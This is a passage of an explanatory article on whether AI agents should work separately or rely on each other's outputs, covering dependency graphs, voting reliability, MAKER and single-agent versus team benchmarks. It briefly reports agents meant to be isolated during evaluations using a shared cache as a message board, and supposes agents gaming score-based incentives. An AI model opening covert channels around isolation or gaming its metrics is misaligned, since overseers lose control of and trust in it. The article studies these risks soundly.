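# Independent and interdependent AI agents: the trade-offs of relying on one another's outputs

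## What it means for one agent to depend on another

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents now in use consist of a large language model and software that lets it run searches, open files, operate other programs and keep notes. A developer who puts several agents on one task, or into one computing environment, has to decide whether each will work alone or act on what the others produce. This decision affects how often the final result is right, what it costs, how far one agent's mistake can spread and how much of the work a person can follow.

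*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a developer has fixed the order of the model calls beforehand, while an agent chooses each step based on the last one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) describes an agent's operation as a loop. At each step, the model receives a history *h* and chooses an action *a* = π(*h*), where π is the model's way of deciding. The environment returns an observation *o*, and the software adds the pair (*a*, *o*) to the history before the next step.

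An agent acts on whatever its history contains. It has an *output dependence* on another agent when it uses something the other produced as an input to its own work, so that the other's output becomes part of that history.

Suppose a firm is thinking of buying a smaller company and has three agents prepare a report on it. An accounts agent reads the company's filings and works out what it owes. A contracts agent reads its loan agreements and supply contracts, and a valuation agent proposes a price. Assume that each gives the right answer to its question 90% of the time. (The number is invented, but the work is not far-fetched: one benchmark that Kim and colleagues used sets agents the tasks of an entry-level financial analyst, and their agents searched merger news and company filings.)

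If the valuation agent takes its debt figure from the accounts agent, the dependence runs one way. If the accounts agent also rereads the filings whenever the proposed price looks odd, each depends on the other, which makes them *interdependent*. Engineers who study power grids and water supplies make the same distinction. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* quotes the 2001 definitions of Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, who called a link a dependency when the state of one system influences the other or the other relies on it, and an interdependency when this holds in both directions.

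*Coupling* is how strongly and how quickly a change in one agent's output changes what another does. An extra 10 million of debt takes roughly 10 million off the price, so the valuation agent is tightly coupled to the debt figure, but it is only loosely coupled to the wording of a paragraph about a minor lawsuit. An agent that rereads a shared spreadsheet at every step will take in an error within seconds, whereas if it receives a finished file each evening, someone has the afternoon to notice the error first. Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* lists coupling separately from the kind of dependency, since a link of any kind can be tight or loose.

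### How agents affect one another

One agent most obviously depends on another through messages, as when the valuation agent reads a figure that the accounts agent sends. An experiment at Tampere University shows why removing the message channel may not be enough to keep agents separate.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, ran groups of four agents that could not send messages and had no hint that other agents existed. Two of the four each held half of one calculation. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another those of 659838, and each had to report the product of the two sums, though neither had the other's number. The prompt offered each agent a store for intermediate results and described it as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. One agent saved its sum, 34,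 and the other saved 39. Each then listed the store again, found an entry it had not written, read it, and submitted the product, 1326.

With a shared store, both agents reached the right product in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. When each agent had a private store with an identical interface, the count was 0 of 50 in both versions. An ordinary sentence in the prompt, telling the agents to check their workspace again before submitting, made a large difference. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs with that sentence and in 1 of 50 without it. The task also made discovery easy, because its text gave the names under which the missing values appeared in the store. The researchers claim only that the agents used each other's results, not that they intended to communicate. That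 still matters to a designer, because a store that two agents can write to and read from is a channel, whatever it is called. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during evaluations used a shared software cache as a message board.

Agents can also affect each other without passing any information. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists tools, model services, knowledge bases, verifiers and human support among the resources agents may share. If the contracts agent uses up the day's quota of database searches, the accounts agent cannot run any more that day. If all three agents send questions to the same lawyer, each agent makes the others wait longer.

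Delegating authority creates a stronger dependence. An agent that hands out subtasks decides what the others look for, and it may let them use its permissions to open files or spend money. Reid and colleagues point out that the agents given subtasks generally cannot see the whole task, so doing their own parts well does not fix a badly divided job.

Incentives link agents even when no one delegates anything. Suppose the buyer scores the contracts agent by how many problems it flags and the valuation agent by how many deals go through. The contracts agent can then raise its score by overstating problems, and the valuation agent can raise its own by discounting those reports. Reid and colleagues expect similar tensions within a single organization when departments deploy their own agents that draw on the same limited resources, even though nobody has told the agents to compete.

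Last, agents may share an origin. Three agents that run on the same model, read the same database or follow the same mistaken instruction can all misread the same footnote without communicating. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a safety standard for vehicle electronics, distinguishes it from *cascading failure*, in which one part's failure causes another's. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more parts fail, so cutting every link between the agents would stop a cascade but would not prevent a common-cause failure.

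These routes overlap in practice. For example, a shared memory is both a resource and a channel, and if someone has filled it with wrong data, it is also a common cause of errors. Rinaldi and colleagues made the same point about infrastructure, in a passage reprinted on a Penn State course page. They wrote that their classes of interdependency have distinct characteristics but are not mutually exclusive.

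### Five shapes

A *dependency graph* has a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output enters another's input. Most designs are variations on five shapes.

A single agent can be drawn as one point with no arrows, because it doesn't depend on another agent. It reads the accounts, then the contracts, then sets the price, and it keeps everything it has found in one history. Kim and colleagues still count it as one agent when it uses tools or reviews its own work, because all the decisions come from a single loop.

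An independent set has several points and no arrows between them. The agents send their results to a final step that combines them. Kim and colleagues had this step join the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, to measure what parallel work achieves by itself. Other designs take a vote or pass the candidate answers to a judge.

In a pipeline, outputs pass in one direction, such as from accounts to contracts to valuation. Later agents depend on earlier ones, but the agents are not interdependent because nothing flows back. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) classes pipelines and tree-shaped structures as hierarchical systems, in which a developer divides the task and assigns the parts in sequence. Its example is MetaGPT, which develops software by following written operating procedures.

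In a star arrangement, the coordinator in the middle has an arrow out to each specialist and an arrow back, so the coordinator and each specialist depend on each other. Over several rounds, the specialists also become interdependent, even though they never communicate directly, because what the contracts agent finds on Monday shapes the question the coordinator asks the accounts agent on Tuesday.

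In a peer mesh, each agent depends on every other. Kim and colleagues tested a version in which the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. The researchers also tried a hybrid, a star with some direct links among the specialists.

| Shape | Arrows, *n* agents | Arrows, 10 agents | Model calls grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | – | *k* |
| Independent set | *n*, all to the final step | 10 | *nk* |
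| Pipeline | *n* − 1 | 9 | *nk* |
| Star (plus a coordinator) | 2*n* | 20 | *rnk* |
| Peer mesh | *n*(*n* − 1) | 90 | *dnk* |

*k* is the number of steps each agent takes, *r* the number of rounds the coordinator runs and *d* the number of rounds of debate. The growth rates come from Kim and colleagues, except the pipeline's, which is based on the assumption that each agent takes its *k* steps once. At ten steps per agent, a single agent makes about 10 calls and three independent agents make about 30. A star or a mesh with three agents makes about 90 over three rounds, unless the designer gives each agent fewer steps to compensate.

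Such a drawing can mislead if it leaves out arrows. If it had arrows only for messages, the Tampere agents would appear as four unconnected points. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a way to derive a fuller graph from a program's code. The graph would still leave out incentives, but it includes prompts, memory and tools as well as agents, so a developer can see which agents share a memory and how an untrusted input might reach a powerful tool.

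### Three meanings of "independent"

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word *independent*, which people use to mean at least three things: that agents do not communicate, that their errors have no shared cause, or that different parties control them. The ISO definition used in safety engineering, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* reproduces, combines the last two. It covers both the absence of dependent failure between elements and the "organizational separation of the parties performing an action".

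A system can have any one of the three kinds of independence without the others. Three copies of one model in sealed environments do not communicate, but one company controls them all and they may well make the same mistakes. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a price work for different owners, but they communicate constantly and may run on the same model. Agents can also communicate to some extent and still make errors that have no shared cause. If two agents use different models and data, and message each other only about who will use the search tool next, one can hardly pick up the other's misreading of a balance sheet.

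Here, an *independent architecture* is one in which the agents work without seeing one another's outputs and a final step combines their results. The term does not imply that their errors are independent. That must be measured, and reliability calculations show how much it matters.

### The arithmetic of three agents

Let the three agents work as a chain. The accounts agent finds the company's debt, the contracts agent uses that figure to work out how much the lenders could call in after a sale, and the valuation agent takes the result off the price. If one wrong answer anywhere spoils the report, the chance of a good one is

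0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 72.9%.

Now put one yes-or-no question to all three agents instead: can the main lender demand its money back if the company changes hands? The final step takes the majority answer. It is right when all three agents are right, or when exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, or 97.2%.

The chance that at least one of the three is right is the chance that they are not all wrong:

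1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, or 99.9%.

Reliability engineers call these the series, *r*-out-of-*n* and parallel models. NIST, the US standards institute, describes them in its handbook, where they apply to hardware and use the probability that a component still works at a given time. Here we use the probability that an answer is right instead.

The 99.9% figure is the easiest of the three to misuse. It exceeds the majority figure by 2.7 points because it includes the cases in which one agent is right and two are wrong. To get those cases right, the final step has to choose the one agent's answer over the other two. A step that picked an answer at random would be right 90% of the time, no better than one agent alone. So the figure is useful only where a person or a program can recognize the right answer on seeing it. This is plausible for the question about the lender, because an agent that has found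 the clause can cite the page and a lawyer can check it in the contract, but nobody can look up the right price for a company in the same way.

The chain's 72.9% and the voters' 97.2% are not a fair comparison of the two arrangements, because the voters answered one question while the chain answered three, each depending on the one before. A single agent that took the same three steps, with 90% accuracy at each, would also finish at 72.9%. A fairer comparison uses three voters at each step of the chain, which raises the result to 0.972³, or about 91.8%, but requires nine agents instead of three. Voting also improves accuracy only if each agent is right more than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time on the yes-or-no question, the majority would be right 35.2% of the time.

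All three figures assume that the agents' errors are statistically independent, meaning that the chance of two agents failing together is the product of their separate chances of failing. NIST states a condition of this kind for each of the models. If the three agents are instead always right or wrong together, every figure becomes 90%, which improves the chain's result and removes the vote's advantage. The chain figure also assumes that no later agent notices an earlier mistake, whereas a good pipeline is designed so that later agents do.

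### What the choice trades

Whether agents depend on one another affects accuracy, cost, speed, containment of failure and human control. The nine agents illustrate the effect on cost. Agents that can run side by side are faster than a chain in which each waits for the one before. Separating agents keeps errors from spreading, but it also keeps out corrections. The effect on human control is less clear. A single agent leaves one history to read, and a coordinator gives a supervisor a single point at which to step in, but Reid and colleagues warn that the coordinator's own limitations can become bottlenecks for the whole system. They also write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", so testing the agents one at a time will not settle these trade-offs.

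Designers and researchers favor three approaches. Some would keep agents separate and combine their results, so that no agent can pass its mistake to another before the final step. Others would keep dependent work inside one agent, arguing that every handover loses some of the information the next step needs. A third group would link specialists, through a coordinator or by direct exchange, arguing that a large task may require more reading and more kinds of skill than one agent can provide, and that agents that see each other's work can correct it.

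## The case for separate agents whose results are combined

Designers who keep agents separate accept that every agent will sometimes be wrong. They argue that a system can still be right much more often than any single agent, as long as the agents make errors independently and a simple rule combines their results. The vote that raised accuracy from 90% for each of three agents to 97.2% for the group is a small example. Two results that predate language models show how much combining can improve accuracy and when it fails to.

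### Condorcet's jury and von Neumann's machine

The jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters' errors are statistically independent. Under those conditions, the chance of a correct majority rises toward 100% as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, which cannot tie). If *p* is 0.6, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

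The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares votes to independent tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of votes grows, the share that are correct settles near *p*, the probability that each vote is correct. The majority in a large group is therefore likely to be right if *p* is above one half, but larger groups do worse if *p* is below one half. If *p* is 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, and a single voter would do better than any group. Keeping voters or agents separate does not rule out common-cause failure.

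In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann took up a harder case, in which the parts that count the votes are as unreliable as the rest. He was thinking of relays, vacuum tubes and nerve cells. In a long calculation, their small errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss, unless the machine corrects them along the way.

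His basic remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and pass their outputs to a "majority organ", a component that repeats whatever signal at least two of its three inputs carry. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then two or more are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority organ itself malfunctions with probability ε, so the chance of a wrong output is

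ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η = 0.1 and a perfect majority organ, this comes to an error rate of 2.8% for three voting agents. If the majority organ fails 1% of the time, the error rate rises to 3.7%. The result can never be more reliable than the organ that counts the votes. Once that organ's failure rate, ε, reaches one sixth, repeated voting stops helping, and the output's error rate moves towards 50% however good the inputs were.

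Tripling the equipment at every stage of a calculation 160 stages deep would multiply the number of components by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, so von Neumann proposed *multiplexing*, in which each signal travels on a bundle of *N* wires. In the version he worked out in full, the bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each operation adds some errors, so a restoring stage follows it. This stage can shuffle the wires and take the majority in each group of three. If 10% of the wires are wrong, one pass through reliable majority organs lowers the share to 2.8%, and a second to about 0.2%. Without the shuffling, wrong wires could stay together in the same groups and form majorities there.

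Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing in 0.5% of its operations, would need about 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the components of his day. The standard objection to the approach has since been that it duplicates effort. Gács (1986) wrote that reliable computation with unreliable components "must use massive parallelism".

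### Isolation contains failures

Von Neumann also required that no single component or small group of components could make the whole machine malfunction. Designers of AI systems make the same argument for isolating agents. Suppose three agents are separately checking whether the main lender can demand its money back after a sale, and one of them gets stuck in a loop or reads a forged document. The developer can throw away its answer and start a new agent. The other two never saw that answer, so they don't have to redo any work. In the chain, every later agent that had used the answer would have to redo its work.

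Separate agents are also easier to replace, because the developer can test a new one alone without considering how the others will react to it. But separation protects the agents only where the developer has closed the channels between them, and the Tampere agents found an open one in their shared store. It also doesn't stop a wrong answer that wins the final vote from reaching everyone who relies on the result.

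### Asking one model many times

A language model writes by drawing each small piece of text at random from probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. A developer can run the prompt through the same model several times in separate sessions, ignore the reasoning and keep the most common answer, a technique that researchers often call self-consistency. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, note that coding systems often generate several whole programs and take a majority vote over the programs' outputs.

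When a question has many possible answers, voting can find the correct one without a majority, as long as it comes up more often than any single wrong answer. If a model finds the right debt figure 40% of the time and scatters its errors over dozens of other figures, a vote over enough samples will pick the right one. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 40% of the time gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, so voting would make its results worse.

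Whether voting helps depends on how accurate the model is on the particular question. A model that is right on 90% of a long list of yes-or-no questions may get the same 10% wrong every time, and then voting changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with human juries, which may be competent in general but still wrong more often than right on certain cases, such as those with honest-looking witnesses who lie.

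Voting also requires answers that can be compared. It is easy to check whether two agents report the same debt figure, but two memos on the risk of a lawsuit will be worded differently even if they agree. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. That would extend voting to many more tasks, but it would bring back von Neumann's problem, because the part that counts the votes would also make mistakes.

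### MAKER

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, built a system called MAKER that votes on much smaller units than whole programs. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

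Earlier experiments had asked a model to write out the whole solution at once. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. This is expected from the chain calculation, since an agent that makes each move correctly 99% of the time has only an even chance of making the first 69 without an error.

MAKER gives each move to a new agent. The agent's prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which go to the next agent without any of the earlier reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues kept the prompt short because models become less reliable as their context grows.

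The software discards an answer that is in the wrong format or longer than a set limit, which was 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the full run. It then asks again rather than trying to repair the answer. Both faults tend to indicate confusion. At step 539,011, for example, one agent decided that it could move a disk that had another disk on top of it, found three "legal" moves when there should have been exactly one according to the instructions, and kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of space. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong on the order of one time in a thousand.

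The remaining answers count as votes, and the software keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. To work out how often the right answer wins, take the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival. Let each vote be right with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer has some number *w* of wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

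*p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ.

Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends in a win for the rival, and its probability is

*p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ.

The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the odds in favor of the right answer are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ to 1. The chance that a step succeeds is therefore

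1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For agents that are right 90% of the time, ending the vote once one answer leads by two gives 98.8% accuracy and uses 2.4 answers on average. A fixed vote of three gives 97.2% accuracy and uses three answers, or two if it stops when the first two agree. The lead-of-two rule does better because it collects more answers only when the first ones disagree.

The whole task succeeds only if every step does, so its chance is the step's chance raised to the power of the number of steps. Here are the results for 1,048,575 steps with *p* = 0.99:

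| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step fails | Chance that the whole task succeeds | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes an error at a step about 99 times less likely and takes roughly one more answer, which is why the result changes so sharply between *k* = 3 and *k* = 4.

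In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and set *k* to 3. The model's error rate was low enough for that, since at one error in a thousand the formula gives the whole task a 99.9% chance of success. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One step needed 18 votes because some agents had read one of the disk lists from the wrong end and taken the bottom disk for the top one. They chose the same wrong move but wrote the resulting position in two ways, so the software counted their votes separately and neither version got as many votes as the right answer.

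The run took at least three calls to the model per move, or more than three million in all. Meyerson and colleagues answer the complaint about duplicated effort in several ways. The agents voting on a step can run at the same time. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so with *p* = 0.99, raising it by one vote is enough for a task about 99 times as long. Small models are also cheap, and they estimate that a single pass by a reasoning model, even one that never made a mistake, would have cost more than the whole run with GPT-4.1 mini, including the voting.

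Von Neumann needed thousands of copies largely because his vote counters failed as often as his other components. MAKER counts votes with ordinary code, which almost never miscounts. If counting were perfect and errors were independent, components that fail 0.5% of the time would need a lead of only six votes to meet the target for his 2,500-tube computer.

The savings depend on voting after every small step. If each agent made 1,000 moves before the software compared answers, an agent with *p* = 0.99 would get them all right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the software would hardly ever find matching correct answers. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, reaching the same lead would cost about 23,000 times as much.

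### Separate votes, dependent steps

MAKER, often used as an example of what separate agents can do, is only partly an independent architecture. The agents that vote on a move never see one another's answers, but the moves form a chain of more than a million steps, and each agent has to accept the position that the previous vote produced. It is a very long version of the acquisition report's chain, with three voters at each step. The experiment therefore supports using separate votes to protect dependent work, but gives no reason to think that the work could be done without dependence.

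*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of when networks of agents clear their errors. It cites MAKER as a large-scale example of dividing a task and cross-checking the parts, but describes the similarity to its theory as only structural. The theory deals with checks that settle a claim with certainty, whereas MAKER's votes can only make a claim more likely to be right.

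Meyerson and colleagues also extend the containment argument. They argue that an agent that sees one small step and can return only one small answer is easier to confine and audit, and that running several agents separately on each step gives them less opportunity to collude. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and no agent in the experiment was trying to do harm.

### Tasks that are harder to divide

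The Tower of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. The way to divide it into steps is well known, each step has one right answer under the chosen strategy, and the researchers put that strategy in the prompt. A short program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure how reliably models carry out a plan, and that a task where any error means failure tests this well. They call finding the plan a separate ability, "insight", and leave it mostly to future work.

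Part of the acquisition report can be divided into steps, like the puzzle. If the company has 400 supply contracts, a developer can have several agents check each one for a clause that ends the contract if the company is sold, then count their votes on each contract. The same method doesn't work for deciding whether the company is worth buying, because nobody can write out the steps for that decision.

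Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at automating how a problem is split, using multiplication of large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and recombine the results, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces. As the researchers required more votes, the system reached a perfect score on pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers. This suggests that agents can vote on how to divide a problem as well as on its answers. But multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways of splitting it, so the result is little evidence of how well this approach would work on tasks such as valuing a company.

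Voting removes random errors, and most errors in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle seem to be random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received an explicit method for solving a ten-disk version, with the labels shuffled so that they could not rely on memorized solutions. Their accuracy fell with the number of moves, as it would if small random errors accumulated.

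Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the player slides and jumps pieces to swap *n* red and *n* blue ones in a row with one empty cell. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the winning strategy, put each move in a separate prompt and accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. The method failed beyond *n* = 11, which takes only 143 moves. The model almost never made a mistake on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, typically because it left out one piece when copying a long row of identical ones.

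Condorcet's reversal applies to each of those moves. If the right answer has a 40% chance against a single wrong rival, the formula gives it a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes and less than 2% when it is ten. One such move is enough to ruin the chain, however well the model does on the others. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspect answers, as MAKER does, would help much, since a model can be confidently wrong in a short, tidy answer.

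Defenders of separate agents can reply that the voters were too similar. Meyerson and colleagues had already found a few unusually difficult steps in their run, and proposed rewording the prompt for different voters or using different models. Pushkin and Abbé's data partly support this, because the models they compared had trouble with largely different moves. Pushkin and Abbé also suspect that numbering the pieces would prevent many of the copying errors.

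Their solution gives up some of the separation. If the first votes on a move disagree, the model plays eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system counts what these longer sequences give for the disputed move. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle at *n* = 13 in 76% of runs, using about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves.

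Another objection to separate agents is that they can't use one another's discoveries. If the accounts agent learns from a footnote that the company has refinanced its main loan, a contracts agent working separately will go on analyzing the old agreement. The usual reply is that agents that can share discoveries will also share mistakes and distractions. Pushkin and Abbé partly agree, since dividing the task into single moves generally worked better than letting a model see its earlier work. But they also found that on the hardest move of the puzzle at *n* = 15, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right only half the time when it started from that position and every time when it started two moves earlier.

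## The case for keeping dependent work inside one agent

In Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle, GPT-5.2 benefited from having made the earlier moves itself. Some designers expect the same of agents in most real work. They argue that one agent should make all the decisions that depend on one another, because only that agent has seen how each one came about.

### Cognition's two principles

Yan (2025), writing for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made this argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan imagines a user who asks for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. A main agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves the wrong way. A final agent then has to combine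 two parts that don't fit together.

Yan argues that subagents can still misunderstand their subtasks even if each one also receives the original request. In practice, the user and the main agent have usually exchanged several messages, and the agent has used tools to decide how to divide the work. Any detail along the way may change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share their full traces (the complete record of what each one read, thought and did), not just individual messages.

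Full traces don't prevent two subagents that work at the same time from making conflicting choices. Both may understand the game, but the bird and the background can come out in different visual styles because neither subagent saw which style the other chose. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

Yan would by default rule out any design that breaks either principle. This excludes fewer designs than the essay's title suggests, since agents could still work one after another if each received the full traces of those before it. The simplest design that follows both principles is one agent with one continuous history. Yan grants that human engineers settle such conflicts by talking, but thought that agents in 2025 could not do this reliably. Yan argues from Cognition's experience and gives no measurements.

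### What a handover leaves out

An accurate summary can still leave out a decision that the next agent needs to know about. In the acquisition report, the accounts agent has to decide whether 15 million of future lease payments counts as debt. It includes them and reports a debt of 135 million, without mentioning the decision. The valuation agent then deducts the same payments when it forecasts profits. Each agent's work is defensible by itself, but together they count the payments twice, so the price comes out roughly 15 million too low.

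The accounts agent could have added a note about the leases, but it made dozens of such decisions and couldn't tell which ones to report without knowing how the valuation agent would use the figure. An agent doing both jobs could still overlook the problem, but it would have its reasoning about the leases in its history.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, describe a case from a team of agents that debated mathematics problems. One solver reached the correct answer, 55, but the agent that summarized the round reported only that the three solvers disagreed. In the next round, the same solver decided that it had misread the problem and answered 28. Yan describes a similar weakness in 2024 coding tools, including Devin. A large model often described an edit in words for a small model to carry out, and the small model would misinterpret the description if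 it was slightly ambiguous.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the argument a mathematical form. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's history, and *M* a message written using only *C*. Suppose that a reader of *M* has a good rule for guessing *Y*. An agent that holds *C* can do equally well by writing the same message to itself and applying the same rule. Its lowest achievable error rate, *P*ₑ, therefore cannot be higher:

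*P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*).

By the data processing inequality, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), a message *M* written from a full history *C* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does. Suppose accounts agents count leases as debt half the time and never mention in their messages which method they used. Someone who reads only the message has to guess the method and will be right 50% of the time, while someone who reads the full history can always find out.

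The proof concerns the best possible reader, which a language model with a very long history is not. It assumes that *M* contains nothing from outside *C*, so it doesn't apply when another agent has read contracts that the first one never opened. It also doesn't count against teams that share full traces, because a reader who has both *C* and *M* has lost no information.

### Single agents against teams

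Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several linked facts. They gave every design the same limit on thinking tokens, the reasoning text a model produces before answering. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in order and passed messages forward, and another agent combined the results. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticized each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge chose one answer. The table gives the average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

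| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. At 1,000 the single agent led, but at 10,000 only the sequential team, which depends most on handovers, was still clearly behind. Debate beat the single agent in some settings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions and the single agent scored 41.9%, or 45.5% with a prompt that encouraged it to think longer. The results support using a single agent as the default for this kind of question, especially as it used fewer thinking tokens than the teams. They don't show that a single agent is generally more accurate, and the tests involved no tools.

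The reasoning logs suggest why the sequential team fell behind. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed but more often led it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team wrote down the correct answer while reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

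Gao and colleagues asked whether teams that had beaten single agents still did so with a better model. They compared results from the original papers, which used OpenAI's ChatGPT, with their own runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Team and test | ChatGPT: single agent | ChatGPT: team | Gemini: single agent | Gemini: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, programming | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
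| Self-collaboration, programming | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Debate, school mathematics | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The teams' lead over the single agent narrowed from between 8 and 21 points with ChatGPT to between 1 and 3 with Gemini. This is partly because a score of 93.8% leaves little room for improvement, but the teams also removed a smaller share of the single agent's errors, between 6% and 31% with Gemini compared with between a third and almost two thirds with ChatGPT. To get the smaller gain on school mathematics, the debating team read about 35 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote about 13 times as many. Gao and colleagues found an exception in AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the team consistently did better.

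Unlike these tests, *CooperBench* (2026) closely resembles the Flappy Bird example, in which agents build parts of one product. It compared pairs of coding agents, each assigned one feature, with a single agent assigned both. For every model, the pair succeeded less often than the single agent. Adding more agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

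*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model, which answered five times and took a majority vote, with each of six systems that automatically design a team of agents. The vote was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost, although teams running on the strongest models did better on very hard mathematics. This supports the single-agent position less than it seems to, because taking a vote over five separate answers is itself an independent architecture. Some of the teams had come to work in much the same way. In one system running on GPT-5, the agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases.

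The same researchers also built a task on which a well-designed team won easily. The model received 30 days of share prices and a list of trades, and had to identify which investor first (or last) reached a certain profit or loss. GPT-5 with voting was right 57.0% of the time. The best automatically designed team scored 6 points higher at almost twice the cost, but a team that the researchers designed by hand reached 96.5% at about the same cost as the vote. In that team, one agent worked out the structure of the question, others looked up prices and did the calculations for each investor, and ordinary code directed the agents and picked the winning investor. The code probably explains some of the improvement. The task is also easy to divide, because each investor's calculation is independent of the others until the final comparison.

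### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

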